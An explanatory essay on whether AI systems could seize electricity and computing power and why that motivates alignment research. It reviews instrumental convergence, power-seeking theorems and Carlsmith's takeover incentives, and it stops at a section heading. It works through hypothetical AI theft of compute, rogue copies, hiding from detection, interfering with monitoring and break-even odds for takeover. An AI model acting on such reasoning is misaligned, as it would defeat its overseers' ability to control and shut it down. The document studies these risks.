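# Whether AI could seize control of energy and compute, and why that is a reason for alignment work

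## What does it mean for an AI to seize energy and compute?

In a hypothetical seizure of energy and compute, an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes control of electricity and computing power without the owners' permission. Researchers study this as a possible catastrophic risk from AI. People own, power and repair the machines that today's AI systems run on, and can switch them off. People could not switch off an AI system that controlled its own supply, and it could run more copies of itself or train a stronger successor. Researchers disagree about whether any AI system would try this, whether it could succeed and whether people could stop it. These questions affect how much effort should go into alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend.

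### What an AI runs on

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each unit in a large network of simple calculating units affects the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples until the network performs well. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. The model becomes an agent when it has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and permission to take many steps towards a goal.

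The chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. "Compute" means the computing power they provide. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, also uses the word for the surrounding software and buildings. The chips sit in racks in data centres. By 2027, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), one rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and the cooling system will have to remove as much heat from each rack as 30 gas boilers produce. The load can also rise or fall by more than half within a second, so operators are adding batteries.

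A whole site of such racks needs as much electricity as a city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the best public estimates, which the research institute compiles from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In November 2026 the largest site was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of capacity for computing hardware. By comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. About four in five of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's capacity is probably between 740 and 1,450 MW. Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling would bring the site's peak to roughly 1,240 MW. Microsoft is building a larger site in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

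These numbers are small compared with the world's electricity supply. All data centres together, including the many that do no AI work, used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 in 2030. The world consumed 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so the data centres' share was about 1.7 per cent. Electricity is plentiful overall, but developers struggle to get large amounts of it in one place, and to get enough grid connections, transformers, gas turbines and memory chips. The IEA expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027.

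OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The cloud companies in turn depend on chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, chip factories (chiefly TSMC's in Taiwan), electricity utilities, and the technicians who replace failed parts. Any of these could interrupt the supply of compute. To be safe from interruption, an AI system would have to control them or do without them.

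### Training a model and running one

Pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of making a model, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, Bengio and colleagues report. Each chip processes its own share of the examples and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then pool their results, update the weights and begin again. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, for a model with 671 billion weights, sharing a single update over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take about eight days. At that rate, the roughly 235,000 updates in the training run would take about 5,000 years. Fast cables inside one building remove this problem, so developers have built ever larger buildings.

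Training the most advanced models required a single site "until recently", according to *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), but that need is weakening. Engineers have found that machines can take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with little loss of quality, and can send each other less precise numbers. A 10-gigawatt run could be spread across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Those sites would still be very large buildings with known owners. A secret training project would more likely have to use scattered machines on the open internet, where the largest runs up to the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth of the compute behind leading models. Internet training had been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the leading models, which was fast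 enough to catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because a shortage of chips on these networks would limit growth before technique did.

Running a finished model takes much less compute than training one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered for public download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file, small enough for a portable drive. AMD (2026) ran one copy on eight of its GPUs, estimated that more than a quarter of their memory was left over, and checked the copy on 1,319 school-level mathematics problems. AMD's settings let that copy handle up to 64 requests at a time. AMD made no claims about speed, and the set-ups in NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* require 16 to 32 chips, which is probably a better guide to serious use. Kimi K3 was a strong model when it came out. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases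 of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks it second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work by agents. Companies that keep their weights private seldom reveal the size of their models, so we can only guess how many chips one of those models would need.

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and devoted about half of its compute that year to running models. It needed that much because it has around a billion customers. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a single rack of 72 chips running a trillion-weight model in theory works at full efficiency when it serves about 870 people at once. Serving every customer therefore takes many racks, but keeping one copy of the model running takes only a fraction of one.

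A stolen or escaped copy of a leading model could therefore run in an ordinary commercial server room with a few dozen high-end chips. At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI accounted for only 20 to 30 per cent of that total, so most of the places where a copy could run are outside the leading laboratories. Its electricity use would hardly stand out. OpenAI's fleet uses roughly as much electricity per H100-equivalent as one American home, and at that rate a few dozen modern chips would use about as much as a large apartment block.

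The copy could not train a stronger successor from scratch in such a room, but it might improve itself in smaller ways, because the later stages of training need less compute and are less hindered by slow connections. For example, the company Prime Intellect has refined a model of 32 billion weights with the help of more than 800 machines spread over the internet.

### Alignment, loss of control and takeover

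An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, a model may learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the original spot. A system's "aim" here means what its behaviour reliably works towards, and implies nothing about feelings or consciousness.

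Definitions of loss of control differ on whether people could ever get control back. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no agreed meaning. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code's list of possible sources of the risk includes power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, avoiding oversight or resisting shutdown beyond what the assigned task needs. The European definition is more useful for questions about resources because it includes temporary loss of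 control. If a model ran on stolen servers for a week before the police found them, people would have lost control of it for that week.

Takeover is a much stronger notion, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's will. A takeover involves loss of control, but people can lose control without a takeover, and even without misalignment. Stix and colleagues argue that plain malfunctions would still happen occasionally even if alignment were solved. The routes to loss of control in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also include people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system and AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. Alignment research helps less with some of these routes than with a system that has its own aims.

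### Three degrees of seizure

"Seizing compute" can mean anything from misusing a server to ending human control over industry, so it helps to distinguish diversion, covert acquisition and control of supply.

Diversion is an AI system's use of resources it already has for something other than its task. Suppose a company gives an agent a hundred chips to test software, and the agent uses ten of them for a calculation nobody requested. The chips stay in the same building and on the same electricity bill, and the company can end the session. The loss may be trivial, and diversion matters mainly as evidence of how a system behaves, because it takes little skill or opportunity.

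In covert acquisition, the system obtains resources from outside. It might rent cloud servers with money it had earned or stolen, or break into someone's machines and copy its own weights onto them. Researchers use the term "rogue deployment" for copies that run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. The system's options depend heavily on the access it starts with. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent with access to cloud infrastructure has openings that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The system has little need to seize energy separately at this stage, since anyone who takes over a server also gets the power and cooling that its owner pays for. But depending on the owner also makes the copy's position weak, because it can lose everything when the owner finds it in a log, stops paying a bill or replaces the machine.

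Controlling the supply of energy and compute would end that weakness. The AI system would command the power stations, the grid and the chip factories, so no owner could cut it off. To keep control of them, it would also need the labour of the people who run them, or machines able to replace those people. None of this would be quick or easy to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI data centres take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, even though companies build them extraordinarily fast. An AI system could also gain control without theft, because companies may hand the management of grids and factories to AI systems to save money. This is delegation as long as the owners can take the job back, and it becomes seizure if they try to and fail.

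A smaller seizure can do more harm than a larger one. Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by how many people it hurts, how badly, and how hard the harm is to stop, on a scale from minor "deviation" to human extinction. A rogue copy on eight chips might rank at the bottom of that scale, or much higher if it used those chips to attack a hospital network.

People who use obedient AI systems to seize power for themselves pose a different problem, which making the systems more obedient would not solve. The ordinary growth in AI's electricity use is also different, because companies buy the electricity openly to develop their models and serve their customers.

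### The chain of claims

The argument that this danger is a reason to work on alignment rests on five claims. First, some AI systems will have a motive to seek energy and compute, because more of both would serve their aims. Most writers base this claim on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Second, these systems will at some point come into conflict with people, because taking resources against people's will would serve their aims better than trade or obedience. Third, they will have the means, which are the skills and access to take resources on a scale that matters. Fourth, countermeasures such as monitoring, computer security and the off switch will fail. Fifth, alignment research can remove the motive or the conflict, and is a better use of money and effort than the alternatives.

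Bengio and colleagues give a similar list of what loss of control in general requires: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. Motive and conflict together make up the propensity, and means covers the capabilities and part of the environment. Their list has no counterpart to the remedy because their survey makes no policy recommendations.

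A seizure requires motive, conflict, means and failed countermeasures together, so its probability is a product:

P(seizure) = P(motive) × P(conflict, given motive) × P(means, given both) × P(countermeasures fail, given all three)

Putting each factor at 70 per cent gives 24 per cent when they are multiplied, while putting each at 30 per cent gives less than 1 per cent. Moderate disagreements about each claim therefore produce very large disagreements about the danger. The factors also change with the degree of seizure. An AI's job already gives it the means to divert energy and compute, whereas the means to control their supply include power over whole industries. The claim about remedy should not be multiplied with the others, because a reader could accept a high probability of seizure and still prefer to spend the money on better security.

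## Why would an AI want more resources than it was given?

An AI system could have a reason to take energy and compute even if nobody designed it to value them. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, so a system that plans well may seek resources as a step towards something else. Philosophers call such a step an instrumental goal, and something the system pursues for its own sake a final goal. Computer scientists have proved versions of this argument for simplified agents, but philosophers dispute how far those proofs apply to real AI systems.

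### From Minsky to Bostrom

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine whose only task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. As Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) retell the story in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the machine might rationally turn the planet, along with everyone on it, into computers. It could do this without any hostility toward people, because more processors would help it solve a hard problem and the Earth is the nearest source of material for them.

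In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof needed only existing computers, far less than Minsky supposed, so a machine as good at mathematics as Claude would have gained little from the rest of the planet's resources. But the machine in Minsky's story cannot predict how much computing it will need, and its only goal is the proof. Claude worked alongside a mathematician and had no such single goal, so this case doesn't show what a single-minded system would do about a problem its own computers could not solve.

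In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) extended the point to advanced AI systems of any design. Omohundro argued that, without careful design, even a robot whose only goal is to win at chess would resist being switched off and would gather resources, because it can't win games while it is off and could find better moves with more hardware. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

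That definition allows for a designer who counteracts the drives, but Omohundro doubted that this would work for self-improvement. In the conference talk on the paper, posted as *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), Omohundro imagined giving a system a revulsion against changing its own code. The system might then build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer on top of its code that it could change freely. By the same reasoning, a system banned from renting servers might persuade a person to rent them. This assumes that the system treats the ban as an obstacle to its real goal. A system that also cared about the ban's purpose would have no reason to look for a way around it.

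In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes his definition, which covers things that make success more likely for agents with many different goals, in many different circumstances. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things, and listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because people file tax returns for instrumental reasons without feeling any urge to. A companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent machine will have kind goals.

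Bostrom argues that an AI would have reason to seek more resources because advanced technology could use matter and energy for almost any purpose. More compute would let an agent think faster, run for longer or make copies of itself, and spare material would provide backups and defences. Even a goal as small as making 32 paperclips might not limit the resources it sought. After making them, the agent could use more resources to check that there really were 32, and then to check again, as long as it had no better use for those resources and lost nothing it valued by checking.

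Bostrom also named exceptions. An agent may find resources not worth pursuing if it has no easy way to acquire or use them, or if its rivals already hold them. AI systems in 2026 are closer to these exceptions than to Bostrom's main case, a superintelligence without serious opposition, because every chip they might acquire has a price and an owner. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources can gain instrumental value for an AI system, depending on the system and its constraints.

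### How much compute is enough?

A small calculation shows how much depends on the price of compute. Suppose an agent is searching for the answer to a problem, each small slice of compute has the same chance of finding it, and success is worth 100 points. After c units of compute, the agent's chance of success is 1 − e^(−c), where e is about 2.718.

| Units of compute | Chance of success | Points gained from the last unit |
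|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 63.2 |
| 2 | 86.5% | 23.3 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 8.6 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.4 |

If the agent loses 1 point for each unit of compute it acquires, its expected score is 100(1 − e^(−c)) − c. Before that penalty, more compute adds expected points at a rate of 100e^(−c) per unit, which falls to 1 when c is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. An agent that maximises its expected score stops there, with a 99 per cent chance of success. Without the penalty it never stops, because every further unit raises its expected score.

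But each further unit soon adds very little. The tenth is worth less than a hundredth of a point, and cutting the price to a hundredth of its former level only doubles the agent's demand, to 9.2 units. An agent with this goal would convert a planet only if the planet cost it almost nothing. A goal without a ceiling, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, is more worrying because the thousandth unit may be worth as much as the first. Then an agent that finds one unit worth its price will want all the others too.

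An agent that aims only for a 95 per cent chance of success needs 3 units, which is less than the maximiser takes but may be more than the agent has. If its owner supplied 2 units, the agent's chance of success is 86 per cent, so it has a reason to look for a third. It also needs some preference for using fewer resources, since 50 units would meet its target just as well as 3. Modest goals like this are one starting point for designs that limit resource-seeking.

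Now suppose that the owner supplies 2 units, that the agent can use other people's machines without paying, and that anyone who catches it will shut it down before it finishes. The agent's expected score is 86.5 points if it keeps to its allowance. If it takes compute without limit, it can expect nearly 100 points if it goes undetected and none if it is caught. Theft therefore gives a higher expected score only when the chance of detection is below 13.5 per cent. The threshold is 37 per cent for an agent with an allowance of 1 unit and 5 per cent for one with 3 units, so an agent with a larger allowance has less reason to take the risk.

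The risk of detection probably grows with the amount taken. If each extra unit brings a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the agent with 2 units takes about 2.6 more and stops. At 15 per cent a unit, it takes nothing. But an agent can lower the risk by hiding. If the overall chance of discovery is 20 per cent, unlimited theft is worth 80 points and the agent does better by staying honest. If it finds a way to cut that chance to 5 per cent, theft is worth 95 and becomes the better choice. The penalty therefore deters a weak agent but gives a more capable one a reason to interfere with the monitoring.

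### Why extra options help almost any goal

The numbers above belong to one goal and one invented curve. A more general result requires no knowledge of the goal: adding free options never lowers the best value that an agent can attain. If S is a set of options and T contains everything in S and perhaps more, then for any way u of scoring outcomes,

best u in T ≥ best u in S

If T includes every option in S, an agent choosing from T can do at least as well as one choosing from S, because the best option in S is also in T. For example, an agent with ten chips can leave five idle, so it can do at least as well as an agent with five.

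In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to choices that unfold over time. Tarsney models them as a tree in which the agent chooses some branches and chance decides the others. Each complete plan gives the agent a lottery over final outcomes, and a point in the tree is worth as much as the best lottery available from there. If one point offers every lottery that another offers, it is at least as good, whatever the agent's final goal.

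The result holds only if having and considering the extra options has no downside, the agent can pick the best option, and it keeps the options it already had. The philosopher Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that more options take longer to consider, and that having more than others can cause resentment and competition. The condition about keeping old options matters most for theft. An agent that breaks into a data centre gains chips but can no longer finish its task without giving its owners a reason to distrust it. Stolen compute therefore replaces some options with others, and the theorem doesn't show whether the exchange is a good one. Even when all the conditions hold, the agent may gain nothing. Gallow remarks that, if power means abilities with no downside, it is useful in the same sense as free birthday candles, which nobody predicts an AI would hoard.

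Tarsney also proves that no measure of power that holds for agents in general can rank every pair of choices. A thousand chips in Iceland make some things possible that access to a large bank account does not, and vice versa. An agent's preference between them depends on its goal, so we can't predict its choice from the general argument. The argument is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because with that power it could bring about almost any outcome that its other choices would allow. Instrumental convergence is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will borrow ten idle chips, but a better guide to what it would do if it could realistically gain lasting control of the whole supply.

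### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner and colleagues asked whether power-seeking follows from the structure of a situation or whether people only expect it because they attribute human traits to machines. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world has a finite number of states and each action moves the agent between them with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count, from almost nothing beyond the next step when γ is near 0 to nearly as much as present rewards when γ is near 1.

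Their definition of power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take the best total that an agent could collect from a state and average it over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the highest total reward attainable from state s under reward function R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot influence, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, because only one reward is available there. A choice between two places to stay gives 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers, and a choice of three gives 3/4.

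The proof relies on symmetry. In a simple case, an agent has three possible final outcomes: shutdown, and two others that it can reach only by staying on. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Shutdown receives the 10 in two of them, and in the other four the optimal policy is to stay on. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of one alternative turns each case that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. Staying on is also optimal when the other alternative receives the 10, so it is favoured in more cases. With a thousand alternatives instead of two, shutdown would receive the highest reward in only one arrangement in 1,001.

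The main theorem extends this counting to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, where γ equals 1. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another set, and neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid an irreversible shutdown. Under the rules of the video game Pac-Man, for example, optimal policies tend to avoid immediate death, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's score.

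Chips, electricity and other resources do not appear in the theorem. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. The tendency to seek power also disappears at γ = 0 if the rewards of all states come from the same distribution, because an agent is then as likely to go towards few options as towards many. Even a more powerful action is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an action with a power of 3/4 and one with a power of 2/3, and the more powerful action is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

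### Why the theorem does not describe trained models

Real training seldom produces an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent, while their model reveals all of it. They illustrate the gap between optimal and trained agents with a state that offers an astronomical number of actions, only two of which lead to especially useful states. That state has great power in theory, but an agent that could never find those two actions would be better off in a state with fewer options that it knew how to use.

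Another difficulty is that "most" in the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose rewards that encourage the behavior they want. Turner and colleagues accept this but reply that it may be hard to specify rewards that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The theorem cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on the rewards developers actually use.

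The finished model may also pursue something other than its reward function, because different aims can earn the same score in training. The agent that kept going to the coin's old spot was not following an optimal policy for collecting coins, so a theorem about optimal policies would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. A trained model might similarly seek more or less power than would be optimal for its reward function.

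Turner and colleagues show that an incentive to avoid shutdown and keep options open can arise from the structure of a problem, without any human-like desire for power. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over as learned policies improve. Measuring how strong the incentive is in a particular trained model requires experiments.

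### Objections

Gallow tested Bostrom's list by asking what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, it is mildly biased towards those that leave less to chance; in one example with three actions, the probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. When choices unfold over time, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later and, in many cases, towards keeping one's present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

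Gallow adds that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people reach their goals, but few try to become one because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Having more choices is also not the same as having more power. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which lets it choose again if it survives. Roulette leads to more choices, so under Gallow's assumptions a random agent that commits to a plan at the start will probably play it.

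The reply is that these random desires are unlike the goals people give to machines. Gallow's agent may care about every detail of how events unfold, so it is as likely to dislike acquiring chips for its own sake as to like it. Developers train systems to produce results, such as working software, and often care little how the system got there. Resources matter for such goals because the agent can use them later, which an analysis of a one-off choice leaves out. An agent that had to be running tomorrow to finish a proof would not play roulette today. Tarsney, writing partly in answer to Gallow, concludes that the thesis contains "at least an element of truth" but may have limited power to predict behaviour.

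The reply weakens Gallow's case against convergence but does not show that Bostrom's conclusion is right. Developers train systems to pursue goals like finishing the software, but they also train them to avoid certain methods, such as breaking into computers, and a random draw of desires captures neither well. Gallow recommends studying what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

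Other philosophers dispute the logic of the thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In the search problem above, compute promotes the goal by raising the chance of finding the answer. It is much less clear that a stolen server promotes a goal such as "be a good assistant". *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow considers most plausible, but the case for resources does not depend on it, since an agent can use more compute for whatever goal it has at the moment.

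Many goals are also too small or too urgent to make seeking more resources worthwhile. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building better technology or hoarding materials would delay the delivery. The calculation with γ = 0 and the case of the agent that needs only 3 units of compute show the same thing.

Short deadlines discourage long projects such as building power stations, but they can make resources close at hand more attractive. An agent with an hour to finish a calculation has a reason to use idle chips on the same network, because they would let it finish sooner. Small, urgent goals are therefore a stronger reason to doubt that an agent would try to control the energy supply than to doubt that it would divert a few machines. Companies also want agents for work that lasts days or weeks, which gives resources gained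 early more time to be useful.

Some also doubt that AI systems pursue outcomes in the world at all. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of positions and moves that its programmers defined, so more computing power would never lead it to seize hardware, which is not a move in chess. Gallow also asks why smart technology should need desires when most technology does its job without any.

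The objection is right for a chess program, and it counts against Omohundro's example if the robot plans only its moves on the board. It is weaker for an agent that can run code, send messages and spend money, because such an agent can also act on servers and accounts. Tarsney observes that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but that developers can build them into systems that take a goal, make a plan and revise it as things change. Companies have a commercial reason to build such systems because they could replace human labour. Tarsney still calls it a substantive assumption that an agent always maximises its expected score, and doubts a common argument that any well-optimised agent must do so. An agent that plans only loosely towards its goals would have a weaker tendency to seek resources.

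Thorstad most strongly challenges the step from power being useful to catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of escape, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An argument for catastrophic risk has to show that many agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power is useful to them or that they will pursue some of it. An agent might use ten idle chips but refuse to harm anyone to get a thousand. Joe Carlsmith's argument for takeover risk, which Thorstad examines, adds conditions about conflict with people that don't follow from the usefulness of power alone.

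Tarsney answers that intelligence does not guarantee scruples, and that developers may struggle to confirm before release that training has instilled them. Thorstad counters that language models already understand moral limits well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The exchange shows that a model can recognise an unacceptable method that its instructions do not mention. But it is weak evidence of how a model would act, because GPT-4o had no laboratory, no deadline and nothing to gain by choosing differently.

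## Why would it turn against people instead of trading with them?

Wanting resources rarely leads to violence. A company that needs chips, for example, rents them. An AI system that wanted more compute could in principle do the same by selling its work and spending the money. It would attack people only if it expected an attack to serve its goals better than its best peaceful plan. Instrumental convergence explains why extra resources would be useful, but not whether attacking people would be a better way to get them than trading.

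### What makes takeover a rational choice

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He focuses on takeover, but the same conditions apply to smaller acts, such as copying weights to an outside server.

Some of the conditions concern agency. The system must be able to make plans, and those plans must drive its behaviour. A language model may be able to write a good plan for a bank robbery without choosing its words to bring about a robbery. The system must also keep to a plan long enough to finish it, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. Finally, takeover must be among the plans it considers, whereas a person sent out for coffee doesn't consider seizing power to make sure of getting it.

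The system must also care about causing some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and help bring that outcome about. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because an assistant that can run a week-long coding project has to plan, persist and aim at a result. The case is weaker on the time horizon, because a year-long task gives a system a reason to care about that year, while the classic arguments often assume that it will care about the whole future of the universe.

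An AI with the agency and motives needed for a takeover would still attempt one only if its incentives favoured it. Carlsmith lists five factors that shape those incentives: how much the AI values its best peaceful plan, how much it would value the world it controlled after winning, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to win, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

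In Carlsmith's reading, Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky could skip most of this weighing because they assumed an AI that could take over easily, almost certainly and in many different ways. If success is nearly certain, the consequences of failure hardly matter. If there are many ways to take over, the AI can find one that its moral rules don't forbid, perhaps a deception that falls outside its own definition of lying. And if takeover takes almost no effort, a slight preference for control is enough to motivate it.

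Bostrom's example of a paperclip-making AI that seizes the world's resources to check its work depends on that last assumption. If an AI has made its one paperclip and is 99.9 per cent sure that the paperclip exists, controlling the world could raise its confidence by at most 0.1 of a percentage point. If the attempt carried a 1 per cent chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, the expected loss would be about ten times the largest possible gain.

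Seizing control may also gain an AI less than it seems. Carlsmith compares an AI to someone who would happily accept the keys to a flourishing kingdom but could win the kingdom only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. An AI that needed help from other AIs with different aims would also have to share whatever it won.

### The break-even chance

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 points, a failed one at F points and peaceful cooperation at C points. The chance of success at which it is indifferent between gambling and cooperating is

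break-even chance = (C − F) / (100 − F)

The table gives this chance for several values of cooperation. In the last column, the value of success is 20 points lower because the AI objects to lying or killing.

| Value of cooperating | Failure scores 0 | Failure scores −50 | Failure scores 0, success scores 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 12.5% |
| 30 | 30% | 53% | 37.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% | 62.5% |
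| 70 | 70% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 90 | 90% | 93% | never worth it |

An AI that can get half of what it wants peacefully would need at least even odds of success before trying to seize power was worthwhile. Developers could raise that threshold by making cooperation more rewarding or by training the AI to object more strongly to harmful methods. Carlsmith thinks that even fairly imprecise training against bad behaviour might be enough to deter an AI with only a few routes to power, because it would have fewer ways around each objection.

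The table gives less reason for reassurance when an AI's goal has no upper limit. Suppose an AI wants as many digits of pi as possible, and peaceful trade would bring it 1 per cent of the compute it could have after a takeover. If a successful takeover is worth 100 points to it, cooperation is worth about 1. If it would lose only that point by failing, attempting a takeover is the better bet whenever the chance of success is above 1 per cent.

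### Shutdown and rivals

People can also make cooperation worth very little to an AI, and this is the strongest reason to expect conflict. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a new superintelligence with many strange aims, none of which it could best fulfil by keeping people alive and free. People could rewrite it or switch it off, and its aims would then probably go unfulfilled. They could also build a second superintelligence, which might take a share of the universe's resources or destroy the first. The first can't control when people build a rival, so Yudkowsky and Soares think the threat might push even a young AI into acting too early.

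Suppose an AI values peaceful work at 60 points if people leave it alone, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It would then gain from attempting a takeover only if the chance of success were above 60 per cent. But if it expects an 80 per cent chance of being replaced before it achieves anything, peaceful work is worth only 12 points to it, and it would gain from any attempt with a chance of success above 12 per cent.

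Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that companies would have strong reason to replace an AI with one whose goals are closer to their own. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The law treats the AI as property, so the owner may delete it, and the police and courts would side with the owner if it resisted. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects the worst people can do to it.

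Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to hide until people can no longer stop it. It might first put copies of itself where nobody would look, then hire people for small, innocent-looking jobs until it had factories and supply chains of its own. The factories might spread across the floor of shallow seas and run on geothermal or fusion power. They also don't expect a balance among several superintelligences to keep people from being excluded from resources, because once a coalition had divided what was available, none of its members would want to divide it again with a newcomer.

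How far this applies to a system depends on its time horizon. A model that cares only about today's task loses nothing if its developer retires it next month. A failed attempt would also bring on the shutdown the AI feared, so a system that could not hide an industrial project from governments would have to take the risk of failure seriously. However, one reader of Carlsmith's essay expected an AI with alien goals to value even its best peaceful option at close to zero, and to choose plans that looked harmless while they shifted the odds in its favour. Such an AI might cooperate for years while waiting for its chance of success to become high enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

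### The case for trade

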